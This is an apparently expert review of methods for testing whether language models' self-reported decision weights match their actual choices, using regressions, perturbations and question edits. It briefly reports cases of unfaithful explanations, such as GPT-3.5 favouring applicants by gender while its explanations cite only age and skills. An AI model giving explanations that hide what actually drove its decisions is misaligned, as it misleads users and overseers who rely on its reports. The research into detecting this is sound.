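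The linear weights predicted direction best, partly because of how the test averaged the SHAP scores. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its activity and a background mean. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the scores over 2,000 sentences and took the background from 100 others in the same collection. The expected difference between the two means is zero, so the sign of the average score is mostly chance. The scores for individual sentences don't have this problem. Among active features, they correlated at 0.14 with the direction of the effect, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores.

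SHAP scores explain the probe, but the test intervenes on the language model. A score could therefore describe the probe perfectly and still fail the test if the probe relies on features that the language model does not use to generate text.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in ways that should change their sentiment, and checked whether the scores identified the features whose activity changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP reached 0.79 when they added a clause expressing sentiment, but only 0.52 when they deleted a sentiment word. The probe's weights reached 0.61 and 0.50 for the same two edits.

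The researchers could measure the effect of each of the 116 features directly, so they did not need the scores to find out which ones mattered. Scores could help decide which of the full 32,768 features to test first, though correlations of about 0.3 would make the shortlist rough.

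## Regression weights as a measure of what drives language models

Anyone can ask a language model why it made a decision, and the answer usually sounds plausible. Researchers who want to know whether it is true need an independent measure of what drove the decision. Several recent studies take that measure from a regression, much as psychologists did when they captured the policies of human judges:

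1. Show the model many pairs of options, A and B, that differ in known attributes, and record its choices.
2. For each attribute, subtract B's value from A's and divide by the attribute's range, which gives a difference $d_i$ between −1 and 1.
3. Fit a logistic regression, in which the log-odds of choosing A are $\beta_1d_1 + \dots + \beta_kd_k$.
4. In separate conversations, ask the model how heavily it weighs each attribute, and correlate its answers with the coefficients.

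The last step treats the coefficients as the weights the model uses, which is right if the model decides by a weighted sum. If it follows some other rule, the coefficients summarise that rule over the pairs in the experiment, and an accurate self-report might not match them.

### Instilled preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models on choices that followed a known linear rule. They gave each of 100 characters one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. For each character they drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, and the character always chose the option with the higher weighted sum. They then fine-tuned (further trained) two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. Regressions on 50 new choices per character gave learned weights that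 correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the randomly drawn weights.

The weights the models reported correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 (GPT-4o) and 0.50 (GPT-4o-mini). Before fine-tuning, the models' reports correlated with those weights at 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos does not explain the result. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the target weights of half the characters. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

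In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the first experiment on open models. They call the correlation between fitted and target weights decision performance, and the correlation between fitted and reported weights faithfulness. An early saved copy of their main model, Qwen3-32B, had a decision performance of 0.82 and a faithfulness of 0.25. In a later copy, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

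They then compared faithful and unfaithful models internally, and found that decisions and reports relied more on the same parts of the network in the faithful ones. For this comparison they kept only models with a decision performance of at least 0.9, partly to ensure that the true decision process was "close to linear". The finding does not depend on this filter, since the difference between the groups was 0.26 with it and 0.21 without it. But the filter can't ensure that the decision process is close to linear.

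### What agreement with the target weights can establish

Suppose a model gives an option credit for an attribute only if the value is in the upper half of the attribute's range. The credit equals the character's target weight for that attribute, and the difference in total credit sets the log-odds of the choice. The model is applying thresholds, not trading a little more of one attribute for a little less of another. If the experimenter draws the attributes independently and evenly over their ranges, a linear regression of the log-odds on the attribute differences gives each attribute exactly 1.5 times its target weight. Decision performance is then a perfect 1, although the regression leaves a quarter of the variance in the log-odds unexplained. Interactions between centred attributes can go undetected in the same way.

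A linear rule is still the best guess for these models because their training examples followed one. The correlation with the target weights adds little evidence beyond that. Atkinson and colleagues could test linearity more directly because they record the probability of each choice as well as the choice itself. They fit five coefficients to 16 probabilities per character, which leaves some room to check how well a linear model fits.

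The correlations are also a weak test of how detailed the reports are. A report that gave 100 for every attribute the character likes and −100 for every one it dislikes would contain nothing about relative importance, yet it would correlate at 0.87 with weights drawn uniformly between −100 and 100. The scores of 0.74 and 0.75 therefore don't show by themselves that the reports contain accurate information beyond the direction of each preference. Correlating the absolute values of the weights would be more informative.

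A character with weights of 80 and 40 makes exactly the same choices as one with weights of 40 and 20, so a model can learn only the ratios of the weights from those choices. Plunkett and colleagues pool the attributes of all the characters in one correlation, which penalises a model for differences in scale that it could not have learned. Atkinson and colleagues remove this problem by rescaling each character's weights so that the largest is 100.

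### A veto rule

In their third experiment, Plunkett and colleagues tested preferences they had not instilled. The models made 100 choices for each of 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, and the same kind of regression estimated the weights. These weights correlated with the reports at 0.46 and 0.40, and training on the instilled preferences raised the correlations to 0.71 and 0.70. Nobody knows what form the rule behind these choices takes. The regression contains only the five differences, and the paper does not compare it with a non-linear model.

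To see what could go wrong, suppose that a model books hotel rooms described by price, cleanliness and three attributes that it ignores. It rejects any room whose cleanliness is below a threshold. If only one room passes, it books that one, and otherwise it books the cheaper one. An analyst draws price and cleanliness independently and evenly over their ranges, so that a share $r$ of rooms falls below the threshold. In $2r(1-r)$ of the pairs exactly one room passes. With the choice coded as 1 for A and −1 for B, linear regression gives

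$$\beta_{\text{cleanliness}} = 6r(1-r), \qquad \beta_{\text{low price}} = 2\,[1 - 2r(1-r)].$$

Logistic regression gives similar ratios. When a tenth of the rooms fail, for example, the weight on cleanliness is about 0.35 times the weight on low price, compared with 0.33 from the formulas.

A scale from −100 to 100 can't represent a veto. A model that can accurately describe its own rule might report 100 for cleanliness, because a room that fails on cleanliness loses to any room that passes, and 50 for low price. Another model with the same rule might report 33 for cleanliness and 100 for low price, which describes a trade-off that neither model makes. The table gives each report's correlation with the fitted weights, with the three ignored attributes counted as zeros.

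| Rooms below the threshold | Fitted weight on cleanliness, relative to low price | Score of the report 100 and 50 | Score of the report 33 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 1.09 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.99 | 0.68 |

In the first row, the report that correctly describes the priority scores 0.55, while the one that describes a nonexistent trade-off gets the maximum score. In the last row the order is reversed, although the rule and the reports are the same. If the analyst enters price instead of low price, its weights become negative and the 0.55 rises to 0.81.

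Predictive accuracy would not reveal the veto either, just as a good fit did not in Rorer's simulation. When a tenth of the rooms fail, the fitted weights correctly predict the veto rule's choice in about 86 per cent of new pairs. For comparison, in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had eight versions of four language models choose between drugs, policies or software products with four graded attributes. Their logistic regressions predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices in new problems.

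Freedman and Toni also asked each model to name the attribute that mattered most. In 61.0 per cent of cases, the model named the attribute that contributed most to the regression's prediction, meaning the one with the largest $\beta_id_i$ in favour of the predicted option. They conclude that models have only limited verbal access to what drives their decisions. But some of the mismatch could come from the regression. If one hotel room narrowly fails the cleanliness threshold and the other narrowly passes, the difference in cleanliness is small, so price can contribute more to the regression's prediction even though cleanliness alone decided the choice. Freedman and Toni call their regression a reconstruction rather than ground truth, and they report the same overall pattern with alternative behavioural models.

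### Signs of such rules in real models

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) suggests that vetoes and similar rules are a problem in practice. The researchers showed three language models 240 pairs of hotel rooms and fitted logistic regressions to their choices. A language model's willingness to pay for an attribute is the attribute's coefficient divided by the price coefficient, with the sign reversed. In an earlier study, human guests valued access to the hotel's club at 437 Hong Kong dollars a night.

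| Model | Share of log-likelihood explained | Willingness to pay for club access (HK$) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 1,874 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 1,349 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.92 | 849 |

The first column is a pseudo-$R^2$, which measures the improvement over a model with only a constant. Reusens and colleagues calculated it on the same pairs they used for fitting, because they wanted to explain the choices rather than predict new ones.

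Prices in the experiment ran from 1,600 to 3,200 dollars, so no two rooms differed by more than 1,600 dollars, and Llama's figure of 1,874 is an extrapolation. Taken literally, it means that if two rooms differed only in price and club access, Llama would choose the one with access at every price difference in the experiment. That looks more like giving club access priority over price than trading one off against the other.

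Adding a description of the user made this much more extreme. When the user was a student travelling on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheapest room. Price then predicted every choice, so Reusens and colleagues could not estimate the regression. The other two models chose the cheapest room in more than 95 per cent of pairs, and some of their estimates made no sense, such as Llama's willingness to pay −190 dollars for club access. With so few exceptions to the price rule, a handful of pairs probably determined the other coefficients. When the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's willingness to pay for club access rose to 92,562 dollars, mainly because the calculation divides by the price coefficient, which was close to zero.

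Reusens and colleagues treat these cases as breakdowns of the method, which seems right. The same problem could affect the third experiment of Plunkett and colleagues, where the models also choose for described people, such as Jean Valjean. If some of those characters led the models to follow a single attribute or a veto, the fitted weights would be a poor standard for judging the reports. The training might have made this harder to notice, because all its examples of correct reports came from linear rules. It could have taught the models to describe any decision as a weighted sum, and that description would score well against the fitted weights whether or not it was true.

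### Testing people for other rules

Research on people has taken the problem more seriously. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, criticise studies from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone decides by a weighted sum. Their own participants each made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, described by nine attributes. Morris and colleagues fitted six models to each person's choices, the weighted sum and five simpler rules built from three shortcuts:

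- using only one attribute;
- giving every attribute that counts the same weight;
- noting only which option is better on an attribute, and ignoring by how much.

The weighted sum fitted best for only 40 per cent of participants. Morris and colleagues tested the procedure on choices simulated from known rules, and it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80 per cent of the simulated people.

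They also asked participants which shortcuts they had used and how much each attribute had mattered. The correlation between reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Participants were less good at describing their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent named the right combination of shortcuts, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. People can therefore know their weights well but describe their rule poorly, and a test of weights alone would miss this.

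Plunkett and colleagues describe their trained models' accuracy as similar to the 0.80 found in people. The two figures measure different things, because the human fitted weights are averages over six possible rules and the correlations are averages over individuals.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out interactions between attributes. They argue that any resulting misfit adds noise, so their figures are lower bounds on people's accuracy. This doesn't follow, because in the hotel example, fitting the wrong model lowered the score of one report from the veto rule but gave the other a perfect score it did not deserve.

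Mismatched measurements can also make a report look wrong. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. Those who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other people perceived as having it, but not to responses that scored higher on a text measure of it. Experiments with language models avoid much of this mismatch because they state the attributes as numbers. Dividing by the range still assumes that every decibel of noise or square foot of space counts the same, so a model that doesn't weight each unit equally could give an accurate report and still receive a lower score.

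### Perturbing the stated reasons

In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025) fit a linear model around a single decision, as LIME does, so they don't have to assume that one linear rule holds for all cases. They ask a language model to classify a text, state its confidence as a probability, and list the factors behind its answer with a weight for each. Unusually, they then change these weights slightly at random, give them back to the model with the same text and factors, and ask for a new probability. They repeat this many times and regress the probabilities on the weights to get a coefficient for each factor.

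They also fit a quadratic model to estimate the curvature of the probability. They discard changes that are too large, and the limit is lower when the curvature is greater.

The linear fits are modest, with an average $R^2$ between 0.17 and 0.42 across the models and data sets that the paper tabulates. Curvature could explain this, as could randomness in the models' stated probabilities, and $R^2$ does not separate the two. The 2025 paper nevertheless claimed that many language models have "locally linear decision landscapes". The published version of *LAMP* (2026) says more cautiously that the method approximates the landscapes as linear, and the L in the name now stands for "local" instead of "linear".

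Even if the regression fit perfectly, its coefficients would measure something narrower than what Plunkett and colleagues ask about. A coefficient in *LAMP* shows how the stated probability changes when someone tells the model that a factor matters more. A model could follow such instructions consistently even if the factor played no part in its original answer. *LAMP* acknowledges this, and aims to test whether models behave consistently with their stated reasons, without claiming that those reasons are the true causes.

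### Editing the question

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, change the question they give the model. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compares two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It prefers the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swap only the genders, it prefers the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cite age, traits and skills but never gender.

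To do this systematically, they have a second language model list the concepts in a question and rewrite it with one concept changed or removed. A concept's effect is the average change in the distribution of answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the distribution stays the same. They then correlate these effects with how often the explanations imply that each concept mattered.

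| Model | Questions on social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With 30 questions in each set, the uncertainty is large. For GPT-4o on social bias, the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.24 to 0.86.

This method doesn't use a weighted sum of the concepts, so it can pick up rules that a regression on attributes would blur. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asks which is generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answers that this is undetermined, and its explanations cite the question's ambiguity. When Matton and colleagues remove the mention of the men's wealth, however, it often picks the one who was asking for help. Mentioning wealth seems to stop the model from choosing. A regression that coded wealth as a difference between the two men would measure a preference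 for one of them and could miss this effect.

When either of two concepts is enough to produce an answer, changing one at a time makes both appear to have no effect. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest editing several at once. The Kullback–Leibler divergence also does not show which answer a concept favours, because it is never negative.

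### Making the yardstick safer

An analyst who wants to keep the regression can first compare it with non-linear alternatives on held-out pairs. These should include flexible models, such as additive curves and decision trees, and simple rules, such as a veto or a single attribute. In the hotel example with a tenth of the rooms below the threshold, the veto rule correctly predicts every new choice, always taking the cheaper room predicts 91 per cent, and the fitted weights predict 86 per cent. A rule that ignores cleanliness can beat the regression because logistic regression fits probabilities and does not maximise the number of correct predictions.

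Such comparisons need enough pairs to include some where the rules disagree. The veto and the cheapest-room rule disagree in 9 per cent of pairs, so a set of 16 has a 22 per cent chance of containing no disagreement. With 50 pairs, that chance is below 1 per cent. Language models can answer many questions quickly and without fatigue, so there is little reason to stop at 16.

Randomising the attributes keeps one attribute's influence out of another's coefficient, but designs often don't fully randomise them. Freedman and Toni keep only pairs in which each option is better on at least one attribute. This makes every problem a trade-off, but it also makes the attributes correlated. If the levels are equally likely before this selection, the differences between the options on any two attributes have a correlation of about −0.19 after it. Freedman and Toni do balance the order of the options,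 which can also affect the choice. Reusens and colleagues dropped several small models partly because these tended to choose whichever room came first.

Randomising the attributes doesn't reveal a veto, since they were already independent in the hotel example. Refitting the regression on attributes drawn from a second range might reveal one. Suppose cleanliness runs from 0 to 10 and the veto threshold is 1. If the analyst narrows the range to 0–2, the weight of one point of cleanliness relative to price rises about 23-fold. If the true relationship were a weighted sum, the relative weight would not change.

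Direct interventions reveal even more. The analyst can take one pair, vary a single attribute across its range while holding everything else fixed, and see where the choice flips. Freedman and Toni do something similar when they delete an attribute or set it to "medium" for both options, although setting it to "medium" could hide a veto by letting both options pass. In the hotel example, the fitted weights imply that a discount of a third of the price range makes up for the largest possible difference in cleanliness. Offering that discount on a room below the threshold, against a room that passes, would show that the discount doesn't make up for the difference.

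The same queries can replace the correlation as a test of self-reports. The analyst can ask the model to state its rule rather than only give five numbers, use its answer to predict new choices, and count the errors. A report that describes the veto and its threshold would predict every choice correctly, and the report of 33 and 100 would mispredict one in seven.
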